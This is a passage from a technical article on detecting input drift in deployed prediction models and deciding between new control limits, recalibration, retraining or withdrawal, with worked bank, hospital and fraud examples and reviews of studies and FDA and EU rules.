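Input monitoring can also help keep performance figures accurate. In one paper's example, a hospital checks a triage model every month on 90 men and 10 women, which matches its patients. The model raises wrong alerts for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, or 9% of the patients checked. If the population changes to 90% women but the hospital keeps its old sampling plan, the monthly check will still give 9%. The true figure will be about 19%, because the model is wrong for 20% of women and 8% of men. (The paper gives 9.8% and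 23%, which do not follow from its counts.) The error rate within each group has not changed, so the change in inputs alone causes the loss of accuracy.

The bank has a similar problem, because its latest outcomes come from last year's applicants. If it knows how incomes have shifted, it can calculate the model's loss in each income band from the old outcomes and weight each band by its share of this week's applicants. This gives a better estimate of current accuracy, provided that P(Y|X) has not changed.

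Kore and colleagues labelled images with a program that reads radiologists' reports to decide which findings each image contains. If the way radiologists write changes along with their patients, the labels can become less accurate, and so can the performance measured against them. An input alarm would therefore be a reason to recheck the labels, including those used to calculate the AUROC that held steady during the pandemic.

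Supporters of input monitoring accept that the case for it is weaker when outcomes are prompt and reliable. If those outcomes show that performance is stable, monitoring inputs may help people understand the model, but it is not necessary for safety.

### An alarm while accuracy falls

In a study of feeding tubes, drift alarms coincided with losses of accuracy every time. Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, trained a model on 7,081 chest X-rays from Glasgow to check whether a tube had reached the stomach. They then gave it images from a different manufacturer's equipment, from patients of different ages or from a different department. A second model assigned each image a probability of drift, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared these probabilities with those for unchanged data.

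| Change in the images | Typical p-value without the change | Typical p-value with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment manufacturer | 0.41 | below 0.001 |
| Patients younger than 62 or older than 75 | not stated | below 0.001 |
| Emergency department | 0.52 | 0.05 |

The model became worse at distinguishing tube positions in all of these cases. The p-value for the emergency department is an average, so a test at the 5% level would probably have missed the change in some samples.

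Drozdov and colleagues chose characteristics that were likely to matter. Manufacturer, age and department together explained 20% of the variation in the model's internal representation of the images, compared with 58% for the position of the tube. They also introduced each change abruptly and did not test changes they expected to be harmless. The study therefore supports using the test for sudden changes in equipment or patients, but does not estimate how often an alarm would be needless.

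The timing of the input drift in the US Veterans Health Administration's risk score was informative about the decline in performance, but the specific changes were not. Kolla and colleagues found pronounced shifts in 19 inputs between 2016 and 2020, including office visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays and blood pressure readings. Most of the shifts happened between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care and performance declined, so an input monitor would have raised an alarm at about the right time.

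The inputs that Kolla and colleagues had linked to the score's decline probably didn't cause it. When they refitted the score on the 2016 data without those inputs, first leaving out all of them and then one type at a time, performance fell just as much. The score lost precision mainly because hospitalisations and deaths became rarer, which is a change in P(Y) that input tests don't measure.

### How a change in inputs can do harm by itself

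If a model predicted the right probability for every possible applicant, a change in P(X) could never make its predictions wrong, but real models are least reliable where they had little training data. Suppose 1% of the bank's reference applicants had very low incomes and 25% of them defaulted, but the model predicts 12% for this group because it extrapolates from higher incomes. This lowers the predicted overall default rate by only 0.13 percentage points. If the group grows to 10% of applicants, the error rises to 1.3 points, although P(Y|X) has not changed.

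*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes such cases by where the new inputs lie. In a "zoom-in" drift, they concentrate in part of the range covered by the training data, while in an "expansionary" drift they fall outside it. D can be the same in both cases, so the bank would learn more from counting how many applicants fall outside that range.

Researchers have usually treated changes in P(Y|X) as the more serious kind. Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, tested this belief with data whose drift they could control:

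1. They divided real data streams, such as electricity prices, weather records and card payments, into batches and removed any drift within each batch.
2. For most of the streams, they trained a random forest on each batch to learn how the outcome depended on the inputs at that time.
3. They combined the inputs from one batch with the learned relation from another. This let them change P(X) or P(Y|X) separately.
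4. They trained five types of model on 400 cases and compared their performance on 200 cases with no drift, with changed inputs, and with a changed relation. They repeated this 500 times for each stream.

On artificial benchmark data, performance was more likely to fall when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed than when the inputs changed, as most researchers would expect. On the data derived from real streams, both kinds of drift had much weaker effects. There, changed inputs were slightly more likely to reduce performance than a changed relation was, for every type of model except support vector machines, even though Hinder and colleagues had strengthened some of the changes in the relation by flipping outcomes.

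An earlier study, *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), also found that changed inputs significantly reduced accuracy for nearly every combination of model and dataset. Together these results are good evidence that a change in P(X) can be harmful by itself. They are weaker evidence about which kind of drift is worse, because the two kinds were not matched in size. The 2026 comparison also measures how often performance fell, and frequent declines can still be small. Summarizing that work in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) describe the increase in loss on the real datasets as only marginal.

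### The same drift with two fraud detectors

Whether a drift alarm matters can depend more on the model than on the data. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 each. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests flagged between 54% and 70% of the 376 features in each window, and the largest D in a window ranged from 0.157 to 0.225.

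Ozechi then looked for a change in P(Y|X) and found no measurable change. In one check, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell whether a transaction came from the training period or a later window. The classifier's accuracy was 68–70%, and giving it the fraud label did not significantly improve it. The label should have helped if the relation between features and fraud had changed.

This drift affected two fraud detectors very differently. A random forest trained on known cases of fraud showed no significant loss, and its AUROC was slightly higher in three of the four windows than in the training period. The other, an isolation forest, learns without fraud labels and flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last.

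Ozechi attributes this decline to the change in inputs, plausibly, since a detector that looks for unusual transactions may have trouble when ordinary transactions change. But the fraud rate, which affects the F1 score, also fell, from 4.3% in the first window to 3.8% in the last. If the isolation forest had started with a precision of 27% and caught 27% of frauds, the lower fraud rate alone would have reduced its F1 score only to about 0.26, so most of the decline must have a cause other than the fraud rate.

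P(Y|X) may still have changed, since the check for it was not very sensitive. Only about 4% of the transactions were fraudulent, so even if fraudsters had changed their methods completely, knowing the label could have raised the classifier's accuracy by little more than one percentage point. The random forest's stable performance is stronger evidence that P(Y|X) did not change. Someone monitoring only the inputs would have seen the same alarms for both detectors.

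### No alarm while accuracy falls

If P(Y|X) changes but P(X) doesn't, an input test still raises alarms at its false alarm rate, so a test at the 5% level has a power of 5%. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares. The proof covers both direct comparisons of inputs and scores that estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

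*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrates the point on credit data. One scenario changed only the recorded defaults, and every measure that needed no outcomes, including the PSI and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, matched the baseline exactly. Another scenario changed incomes, debt ratios and the use of revolving credit, and a third made the same changes but also flipped 2–20% of the default labels. The measures were identical in these two scenarios. They had to be, because they don't use outcomes, and the paper presents the result as a check that its software works correctly.

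In the 2013 window, the PSI of the model's score was 1.03 before anyone had added drift, four times the credit industry's limit for a significant change. Altering the inputs raised it to 1.21, but the combined severity rating was "critical" in both cases. A lender with such a monitor would have seen a constant alarm and could not have used it to detect further changes in the inputs or outcomes.

Fraudsters have an incentive to cause this kind of silent loss of accuracy. Solozobov points out that they can imitate the statistical profile of legitimate payments while changing how the fraud works. The better they imitate it, the less an input test can detect.

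In many other settings, P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. A recession may change both who applies for loans and how often they default. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that such mixed drift can be detected without outcomes, unlike a change in P(Y|X) alone. But the alarm responds only to the change in inputs, so D would be small if a small shift in incomes accompanied a large rise in defaults.

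### No alarm while accuracy holds

Kolla and colleagues found no notable shift in any input to the veterans' score from 2016 to 2018, before the pandemic, and no significant change in its performance. This agreement between inputs and performance depends on how they measured the shifts. They counted a shift as notable when the standardised difference between the years reached 0.1, a measure of size that does not depend on the number of patients.

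A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on sex alone would have raised an alarm over those two years, even though the model did not lose accuracy. The share of women among the veterans rose from 8.0% to 8.7%, which gives a D of 0.007. With about 5.5 million veterans in each year, the critical value of D is 0.0008.

Even when both the inputs and the loss are stable, the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), may have changed. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, prove that for any classifier of limited complexity, P(Y|X) can change in ways that leave both the best available model and its error rate the same. The best available model can also change when P(Y|X) has not, because a simple model fits different parts of the data differently. Hinder and colleagues conclude that no detector based on a model's loss can reliably identify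 changes in P(Y|X) for every kind of data.

Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. They built streams with input changes at known points and one change in P(Y|X), then divided each stream into sections, including seven in which nothing had changed. On four of the six datasets reported, a common error-based detector combined with a nearest-neighbour model raised more than five alerts on average in those seven sections. ShapeDD, which compares distributions and uses no outcomes, averaged at most 0.21 alerts.

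ShapeDD also detected the change in P(Y|X) in 66–100% of the streams, depending on the dataset. This is consistent with the theory, because the inputs changed at the same moment. ShapeDD also responded to most of the changes that affected only the inputs, so a user could not tell from its alarms which kind of change had occurred.

Hinder and colleagues therefore recommend first comparing distributions to find when something may have changed, then using outcomes to test whether P(Y|X) has changed. If the first test compares outcomes along with inputs, it can also detect changes in P(Y|X) that the inputs alone would not reveal. The bank would have to wait a year to run the second test.

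## Choosing between new control limits, recalibration and retraining

An alarm on the inputs can show that a bank's applicants have changed, but not whether its default model needs repair. The bank can find out in five steps: look for a fault in the data, check that the change lasts, find the inputs that moved, measure accuracy as well as possible, and then choose a response. The early steps take little effort and matter because recalibrating or retraining on faulty data, or on data from a short-lived change, can make a sound model worse.

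### Checks before any repair

After a large, sudden change, the bank should first check for a technical fault. Davis and colleagues note that correcting an error, such as one introduced by a new data standard, can be enough to restore a model's performance. If the bank's income field began to hold monthly instead of yearly figures, every value would fall to a twelfth of its previous size. With a standard deviation of 0.6 for the logarithm of income, D would jump to 0.96, far more than a real change in applicants could cause in a week. If the fault affected only a fifth of the records, D would be about 0.19, which is harder to recognise as a fault, so the bank should also compare some records with their source and look for missing values, unfamiliar codes and duplicates. If it finds a fault, it can correct the stored values, run the test again and keep the faulty records out of any training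 data.

The next step is to see whether the change lasts. On unchanged data, two independent weekly tests at the 5% level both raise an alarm once in 400 pairs of weeks, but in practice this happens more often because neighbouring weeks resemble each other and share a reference sample. A true gap of 0.06 would trigger the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test again the following week at least 99% of the time, so no alarm in the second week suggests that the change has passed. Waiting makes sense for a moderate shift in incomes, but not when the model may already be doing serious harm.

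The bank can find the inputs that moved by ranking them by D and checking which ones also shifted the predicted probabilities. Davis and colleagues suggest that hospitals also track outside events, such as new clinical guidelines, software, data standards and policies. Users may also notice a model's failure before any monitor detects it. For the bank, a new advertising campaign or loan broker could explain the higher incomes and indicate whether they will last. However, the inputs that moved may not be the cause of a decline in performance. Leaving the suspected inputs out of the US Veterans Health Administration's risk score did not prevent its performance from declining.

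The bank then needs outcomes, or the best available substitute. It can reweight last year's outcomes to match this week's applicants, which assumes that each kind of applicant defaults at the old rate. It can test that assumption early by comparing the share of recent loans that had a missed payment in their first three months with the same share for older loans. A sharp rise would be a warning, although early missed payments are not defaults.

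Measuring how well a model ranks loans by risk takes more data than measuring the overall default rate. With 1,000 loans and 60 defaults, the default rate of 6% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. An AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of about 0.07, so a real decline to 0.70 could go unnoticed. Ten times as many loans would reduce that margin to about 0.02. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals, which may never collect enough cases alone, could share the work of monitoring and updating through existing networks for exchanging health records.

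### The condition for each response

| What the bank finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A fault in the data | Repair the feed and test again |
| A change that has already passed | Keep the model and the limits |
| A lasting change, with ranking and probabilities still sound | Re-estimate the control limits |
| Sound ranking, but probabilities that no longer match outcomes | Recalibrate |
| Failed ranking, and enough recent outcomes to learn from | Retrain |
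| Unacceptable errors, and no safe repair | Withdraw the model |

If the bank can't measure accuracy yet, it has no grounds for setting new control limits, because they would stop the alarm without showing whether the drift has made the model less accurate. The bank can leave the alarm open and send applicants unlike those in the training data to a loan officer.

A model's AUROC can fall because applicants have become more alike in risk, even if its predictions are still correct. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over five income bands with default rates of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2%, and the model predicts these rates correctly. The AUROC is 0.64. If only people from the middle three bands apply, it falls to 0.58, and retraining on the same inputs wouldn't help. Before concluding that the ranking has failed, the bank should calculate what the AUROC would be for the current applicants if its predictions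 were correct.

The choice also depends on how the model is used. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the predictions. If the hospital uses the model as a benchmark for its quality of care, recalibration could hide a real improvement. If doctors use the predictions to decide on treatment, the gap is an error that needs correcting.

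### New limits and the danger of an automatic reset

Re-estimating the limits is reasonable when the bank understands the change, expects it to last and has evidence that accuracy has held. The simplest method is to draw a new reference sample from recent weeks and estimate the limits again. The bank could also keep the old reference and raise the limit. If the usual D rose from 0.028 to 0.065 and its standard deviation stayed at 0.009, a limit three standard deviations above the usual D would move from 0.055 to 0.092. But the chart would then need a lower limit too, because a return to the old incomes would reduce D.

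Some monitors reset the reference automatically, for example by comparing each week with the previous one. A slow drift can then go unnoticed, as with KSWIN and popmon's rolling window. Suppose an input drifts upwards by 0.02 standard deviations a week. With 2,000 records a week, the critical value for comparing two consecutive weeks is 0.043. The table shows the true gaps, without chance variation.

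| Weeks since the start | Total shift, in standard deviations | D against the previous week | D against the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.38 |

The weekly comparison would raise barely more alarms than it would on unchanged data, even after the input has shifted by one standard deviation. With the original 50,000 applications as the reference, the critical value is 0.031, and the true gap exceeds it in the fourth week.

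A longer rolling reference is less likely to miss gradual drift. If the bank compared each week with the previous ten, the average lag would be 5.5 weeks and D would be about 0.044, above the critical value of 0.032 for these sample sizes. But a drift of 0.005 standard deviations a week would give a D of only 0.011, even though D against the original reference would reach 0.10 within a year.

The bank can avoid the problem by keeping a fixed reference beside the rolling one. The rolling reference shows whether something has changed recently, while the fixed one shows how far the applicants have moved from the training data. When the bank re-estimates its limits, it can replace the rolling reference and keep the fixed one until it retrains the model. A large distance from the fixed reference need not lead to a repair, but it is a reason to check accuracy again, even if the bank approved each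 small change along the way.

### Recalibration by intercept and slope

A common way to recalibrate is to shift and stretch the log-odds of the predictions. If p is the old probability and p′ the corrected one, then

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b · ln(p/(1 − p)).

Franck and colleagues use this function in their calibration chart, with a = ln δ and b = γ. The intercept a shifts all the log-odds equally, and a slope b below 1 moves the predictions closer together. An analyst can fit the function by maximum likelihood, as a logistic regression with the old log-odds as its only input. The cases used for fitting should not come from the model's training data.

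Suppose the bank has outcomes for 10,000 loans, half with a predicted risk of 2% and half with a predicted risk of 10%.

| Predicted risk | Defaults among 5,000 loans | Observed rate | Corrected by intercept alone | Corrected by intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4% | 3.3% | 4% |
| 10% | 750 | 15% | 15.7% | 15% |

With the slope fixed at 1, the best intercept is 0.52, which multiplies the odds of default by about 1.7. This corrects the overall default rate but still understates the risk of the safer group. To fit both groups, the bank needs a slope that matches the difference between their log-odds:

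b = (−1.735 + 3.178)/(−2.197 + 3.892) = 0.85,

a = −1.735 + 0.85 · 2.197 = 0.14.

Two parameters can match two groups exactly, but they would fit a full range of predictions only approximately. A new applicant with a predicted risk of 5% now gets a corrected risk of 8.5%. If the bank lends only to applicants whose risk is below 8%, it will reject this one, although the ranking of applicants has not changed.

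The slope here is about three standard errors below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many loans, it would be only one standard error below, and the bank would do better to adjust the intercept alone. Franck and colleagues found a slope of 0.17 for a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals. Together with their intercept, that slope changes a stated confidence of 99% to 66%.

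Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the straight line with steps that never go down, so it can correct errors of almost any shape without reversing the ranking. But it is also more likely to fit chance variation when there are few outcomes.

Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities, so a monitor of the model's outputs will raise an alarm if it compares corrected predictions with uncorrected ones. The bank can apply the same correction to the predictions in its reference sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D will then be the same as before the recalibration, because it depends only on the order of the values.

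### When retraining is necessary

If the model's ranking has failed, the bank has to retrain the model, because recalibration can't restore the ranking. Retraining can overfit a small sample of recent cases, so the bank should also recalibrate the old model and compare the two versions on later loans that it didn't use to fit either. Davis and colleagues describe methods that automate this comparison, but they test for statistically significant differences, not for differences large enough to matter in practice. The methods also don't check whether the better option is good enough to use.

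After retraining a model, the bank needs a new reference sample, because incoming data that differ from the old training data may not differ from the new training data. The retrained model's predictions also have a different distribution, even for the same applicants, so the bank needs a new reference sample of predictions too, preferably for cases that weren't used in training.

The control limits have to change along with the reference. The bank can set them by calculating D between the new reference and past weeks outside it. If the reference includes the whole of the last year, no recent weeks are left for this. The bank could instead leave every other week out of the reference sample, which would give it about 26 weeks for provisional limits.

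A successful model can change outcomes and so bias the data needed to update it. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk, and treatment prompted by the model prevents half of the expected cases. The observed rate is 10%, so simple recalibration would halve the predicted risk. Doctors might then stop treating similar patients, and the rate would return to 20%. Davis and colleagues warn that updating can remove useful signals in this way. The hospital would have to account for the effect of treatment before updating the model.

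### When to withdraw the model

A team may be unable to repair a model because it has too few recent outcomes, the outcomes are biased, or the team doesn't own the model. Licences for commercial medical models may forbid local recalibration and retraining. According to Davis and colleagues, drift has already forced hospitals to deactivate some of these models. They also ask when a model should be paused because its performance has declined more for some groups of patients than for others.

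The bank should withdraw the model only if the alternative would lead to fewer or less harmful errors, because even degraded predictions may be better than hurried manual decisions. It could also withdraw the model just for the applicants it handles badly. Either way, loan officers need to know that the predictions have stopped and what to use instead.

### Drift-Triggered Reliability Control

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, automate the choice between recalibration and retraining with a rule called Drift-Triggered Reliability Control (DTRC). Each year the rule compares new loans with those from roughly the previous three years. It averages D over the numeric inputs and the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the categorical ones, then takes the mean of the two averages as the drift score.

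The rule has drift thresholds at scores of about 0.03 and 0.05. It also checks for two signs of failure: an expected calibration error of at least 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.566 or less.

| Drift score | Action |
|---|---|
| Up to the lower threshold | None |
| Between the thresholds | Recalibrate if the calibration error is too high, otherwise none |
| Above the upper threshold | Retrain, and also recalibrate if either sign of failure is present |

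Rahman and Tabassum tested the rule on 1,347,681 loans from 2007 to 2018, of which 20% defaulted. They trained a boosted-tree model on loans made before 2010 and evaluated it on each of the next nine years. Retraining cost 5 units and recalibration cost 1. In the next table, volatility is the sum of the average yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
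|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| DTRC | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

In the first three rows, yearly recalibration by isotonic regression reduced the calibration error by about a quarter but did not change the ranking, while retraining improved both. Recalibration also made the results vary more from year to year, which Rahman and Tabassum attribute to a flexible method reacting to short-term noise.

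DTRC retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, which comes to 7 units at the stated costs. The reported cost of 12 is correct only if it includes the initial training, which is not counted for the policy without updates. Rahman and Tabassum emphasise DTRC's low volatility, a measure that also penalises improvements. When they counted only the years in which performance declined, yearly retraining was steadier than DTRC. They chose DTRC's thresholds using the same nine years they used to evaluate it, so its results are probably too favourable. A version with one fewer recalibration had a lower average calibration error, 0.026, but they preferred the less volatile version.

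A more serious weakness of the rule itself is that it allows no action when the drift score is below the lower threshold, whatever the outcomes. Default rates could double in every income band without triggering a repair, even though the rule measures calibration every year. Averaging across the five numeric inputs also dilutes a change in any one of them. If only one moved, its D would have to reach about 0.3 before the rule allowed any action. A bank that has current outcomes should treat a failure of calibration or ranking as sufficient reason for a repair.

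### AEGIS and the share of drifted inputs

*AEGIS* separates two questions that DTRC combines: whether a newly retrained model is fit for release, and whether the model already in use is still safe. Its sepsis-prediction demonstration applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction to each of 34 inputs. The drift score is the share of inputs for which the test finds a significant change. A score between 0.30 and 0.70 counts as minor drift, and one above 0.90 as major drift.

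AEGIS puts the new model through four checks in order. It rejects the model if a safety measure is below its floor, for example if sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases detected) is below 0.65. It calls for a clinical review if the model is close to the floor or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model. Minor drift leads to conditional approval with closer monitoring, and a model that passes every check gets full approval. Major drift or poor performance on new data can trigger a separate alarm about the model in use.

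Four artificial scenarios produced the following decisions:

| Scenario | Share of inputs drifted | New model's sensitivity | Decision on new model | Alarm on model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from a second hospital | 0.41 | 0.81 | Conditional approval | No |
| Second hospital's data mixed into training | 0.00 | 0.70 | Clinical review | No |
| Extreme rescaling of 100 records | 1.00 | 0.70 | Approval | Yes |
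| 25,000 corrupted records | 1.00 | 0.43 | Rejection | Yes |

These results confirm that the software follows its rules, but they also show two problems. First, the gap between 0.70 and 0.90 is a deliberate buffer, but because of the order of checks, a share of 0.80 triggers neither conditional approval nor an alarm, so a new model could face fewer restrictions after a larger drift. Second, although the design calls for quality control of incoming data, the experiment added every batch to the training data regardless of the decision. In the last scenario, corrupted records made up just over half of the training data, which the check for a faulty feed should prevent.

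In a test with unaltered data from two hospitals, the drift score rose with the number of patients per batch. Each hospital supplied 100 batches of each size. With 100 patients per batch, an average of 15% of the inputs tested as drifted between hospitals, and no batch reached the threshold of 0.30. With 500 patients the average was 40%, and every batch reached the threshold. With 1,000 it was 54%. The difference between the hospitals was the same throughout, so a cut-off chosen for one batch size doesn't mean the same thing at another. No batch from the original hospital caused a false alarm, but 100 batches can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

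AEGIS keeps a fixed set of test cases and a fixed performance reference so that a series of small declines can't add up unnoticed. In a second demonstration, on outlining brain tumours in scans, the last approved model scored 0.742 for overlap with experts' outlines. The next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and AEGIS rejected them all because they were worse than the approved model. If it had allowed a decline of slightly more than 0.019, it would have approved the first of the five and made it the new standard. Each of the others would then have passed in turn, for a total decline of 0.044. The only limit on the loss would have been the floor of 0.676, set from the fixed reference.

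### Medical rules on changes authorised in advance

A manufacturer of medical AI may need a regulator's permission before it changes a model. In the United States, it can ask for that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

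The guidance is not binding, and a plan doesn't authorise every update. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that it gives no general permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also describes when a change still requires a new application. A plan could, for instance, specify recalibration by intercept and slope, the number of outcomes required and the accuracy the corrected model must reach. It would not cover an unforeseen kind of retraining. New limits on a separate drift monitor leave the device's predictions unchanged, so they are less likely to raise the question of whether a new application is needed.

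One manufacturer has used such a plan to retrain Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated device had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients who were not in its training data. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

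Researchers found a plan for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The rules may develop further. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on plans for medical devices in general among the FDA's 2026 priorities, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is again a priority for fiscal 2027.

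The European Union has no full equivalent. Its AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this definition must be. The Medical Devices Regulation also applies, and *AEGIS*, published in October 2026, found no counterpart to the American plan in EU law. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that a December 2025 proposal would let manufacturers agree a change plan with a notified body, one of the organisations that certify devices in the EU. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* adds that manufacturers could then make the specified changes without notifying that body beforehand.

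## Retraining on an alarm or on a timetable

A company can retrain its model on fixed dates or wait for an alarm. Waiting avoids retraining when nothing has changed, and an alarm can come months before the next fixed date. A timetable needs no detector, threshold or reference sample, and staff can plan the checks and approvals. It also limits the damage from concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, which an alarm based on inputs misses.

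### What each policy costs

Let R be the cost of one retraining, including staff time and checks, and S the weekly cost of a stale model, one that a harmful change has made less accurate. Suppose that c harmful changes happen each year at random times and that retraining repairs the model completely. If a team retrains N times a year at equal intervals, a change lasts half an interval on average, or 26/N weeks. The yearly cost of the timetable is

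N · R + c · (26/N) · S.

For alarms, let f be the number of needless alarms a year, which includes false alarms and alarms about harmless changes. Let u be the share of harmful changes that the monitor misses, w the weeks it takes to detect the others, and v the weeks that a missed change lasts before someone notices. The yearly cost is

(f + c) · R + c · [(1 − u) · w + u · v] · S.

In an invented example, a card company pays $10,000 (R) to retrain its fraud model and loses $2,000 (S) each week the model is stale. One harmful change (c) happens each year. The cheapest timetable has √(26cS/R), or about 2.3, retrainings a year. Retraining twice a year costs $20,000, plus $26,000 in losses from an average of 13 stale weeks. The company's monitor detects changes after three weeks, but a change it misses leaves the model stale for a year. The table also includes a mixed policy, which adds one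 planned retraining a year to the alarms and so halves the time a missed change lasts.

| Needless alarms a year | Harmful changes missed | Alarms only | Alarms and one planned retraining | Two planned retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $45,600 | $43,200 | $46,000 |
| 1 | none | $26,000 | $36,000 | $46,000 |
| 1 | 50% | $75,000 | $54,000 | $46,000 |
| 4 | 20% | $75,600 | $73,200 | $46,000 |

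The three policies cost about the same if the detector raises one false alarm and misses a fifth of changes. Retraining on alarms is much cheaper with a good detector, but it costs far more than retraining on a timetable if the input test misses half of the harmful changes. A single weekly test at the 5% level would produce 2.6 false alarms a year, or $26,000 of needless retraining.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, uses similar costs to decide about one alarm at a time. The rule is to retrain when

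probability of a shift > cost of needless retraining / cost of keeping a stale model.

This is exact if retraining costs the same whether or not the data have shifted. If the card company's next planned retraining is 26 weeks away, a stale model would cost $52,000 by then, so a 19% probability of a harmful shift justifies retraining now. If the next retraining is 13 weeks away, the probability would have to be 38%.

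A p-value does not give this probability. Suppose the chance of a harmful change in any week is 1 in 52, and the test has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. The probability of a harmful change after an alarm is then 24%. That justifies retraining in the first case, but in the second the company should look for more evidence. Katz suggests fitting a simple "shadow" model to recent data. If it clearly beats the deployed model, the data have probably changed. If both do badly, the cause may be faulty inputs or labels.

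A bank that waits a year for loan outcomes gains much less from an early alarm, because a model retrained immediately would only relearn the default rates from before the change. The alarm is still a reason to lend more cautiously in the meantime.

### Alarms and timetables with the same budget

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares retraining on an alarm with retraining on a timetable, under the same limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The main experiment used artificial streams of 10,000 cases with concept drift from the midpoint. One alarm sounded when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other used ADWIN, a detector that compares average errors in the older and newer parts of a window. The table shows the accuracy, after the drift began, of a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

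| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Drift that alternates between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The timetable's lead under abrupt and gradual drift was statistically significant. The error threshold's lead under alternating drift was not.

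Both alarms used their retraining budgets badly. The error threshold triggered 66–77% of its retrainings before any drift had happened. It sounded when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. The usual rate was 23.8%, and chance typically moves a 200-case rate by about three percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift.

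The comparison is therefore partly between a timetable and poorly set alarms. However, Dasari had calibrated the alarms on sample streams, as a real team might, and found that settings that raised few false alarms on one stream could raise many on another. When retraining took longer, accuracy with the error threshold under abrupt drift rose from 49% to 72%, because the threshold could not trigger again while a new model was being prepared. A minimum interval between retrainings should have a similar effect.

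On loans from LendingClub, retraining on a timetable scored 70.4%, compared with 69.2% for ADWIN and 66.7% for the error threshold. These figures assume that the lender learns immediately whether each loan will default. Neither alarm monitored inputs. An input alarm might have triggered unnecessary retraining on a set of card transactions that Dasari examined while searching for suitable data. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests found shifts in 190 of the 428 features, but the model showed no consistent loss of accuracy.

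*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also found that, under a rule fixed before the experiment, a system that decides when to retrain had no overall advantage over periodic retraining. The system's benefit appeared on 30 streams without drift, where it never retrained and the timetable triggered three retrainings per stream.

### Schedules that take cost into account

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, measure the total cost of a schedule as

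α · number of retrainings + sum of the model's error rates over all periods.

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. They also derive an upper limit on the best number of retrainings, T − √(α/L). T is the number of periods, and L is the most that using training data one period newer can change the error rate. Suppose a team plans for 12 months, α is 1, and using data one month newer changes the error rate by at most half a percentage point. The limit is then below zero, so the team should not retrain.

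They compared several policies over a range of values of α. The alarms in this table use a 5% significance level. Lower costs are better.

| Data | KSWIN alarm | ADWIN alarm | Fitted timetable | Forecasting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 3.90 | 2.81 | 2.90 | 2.58 |
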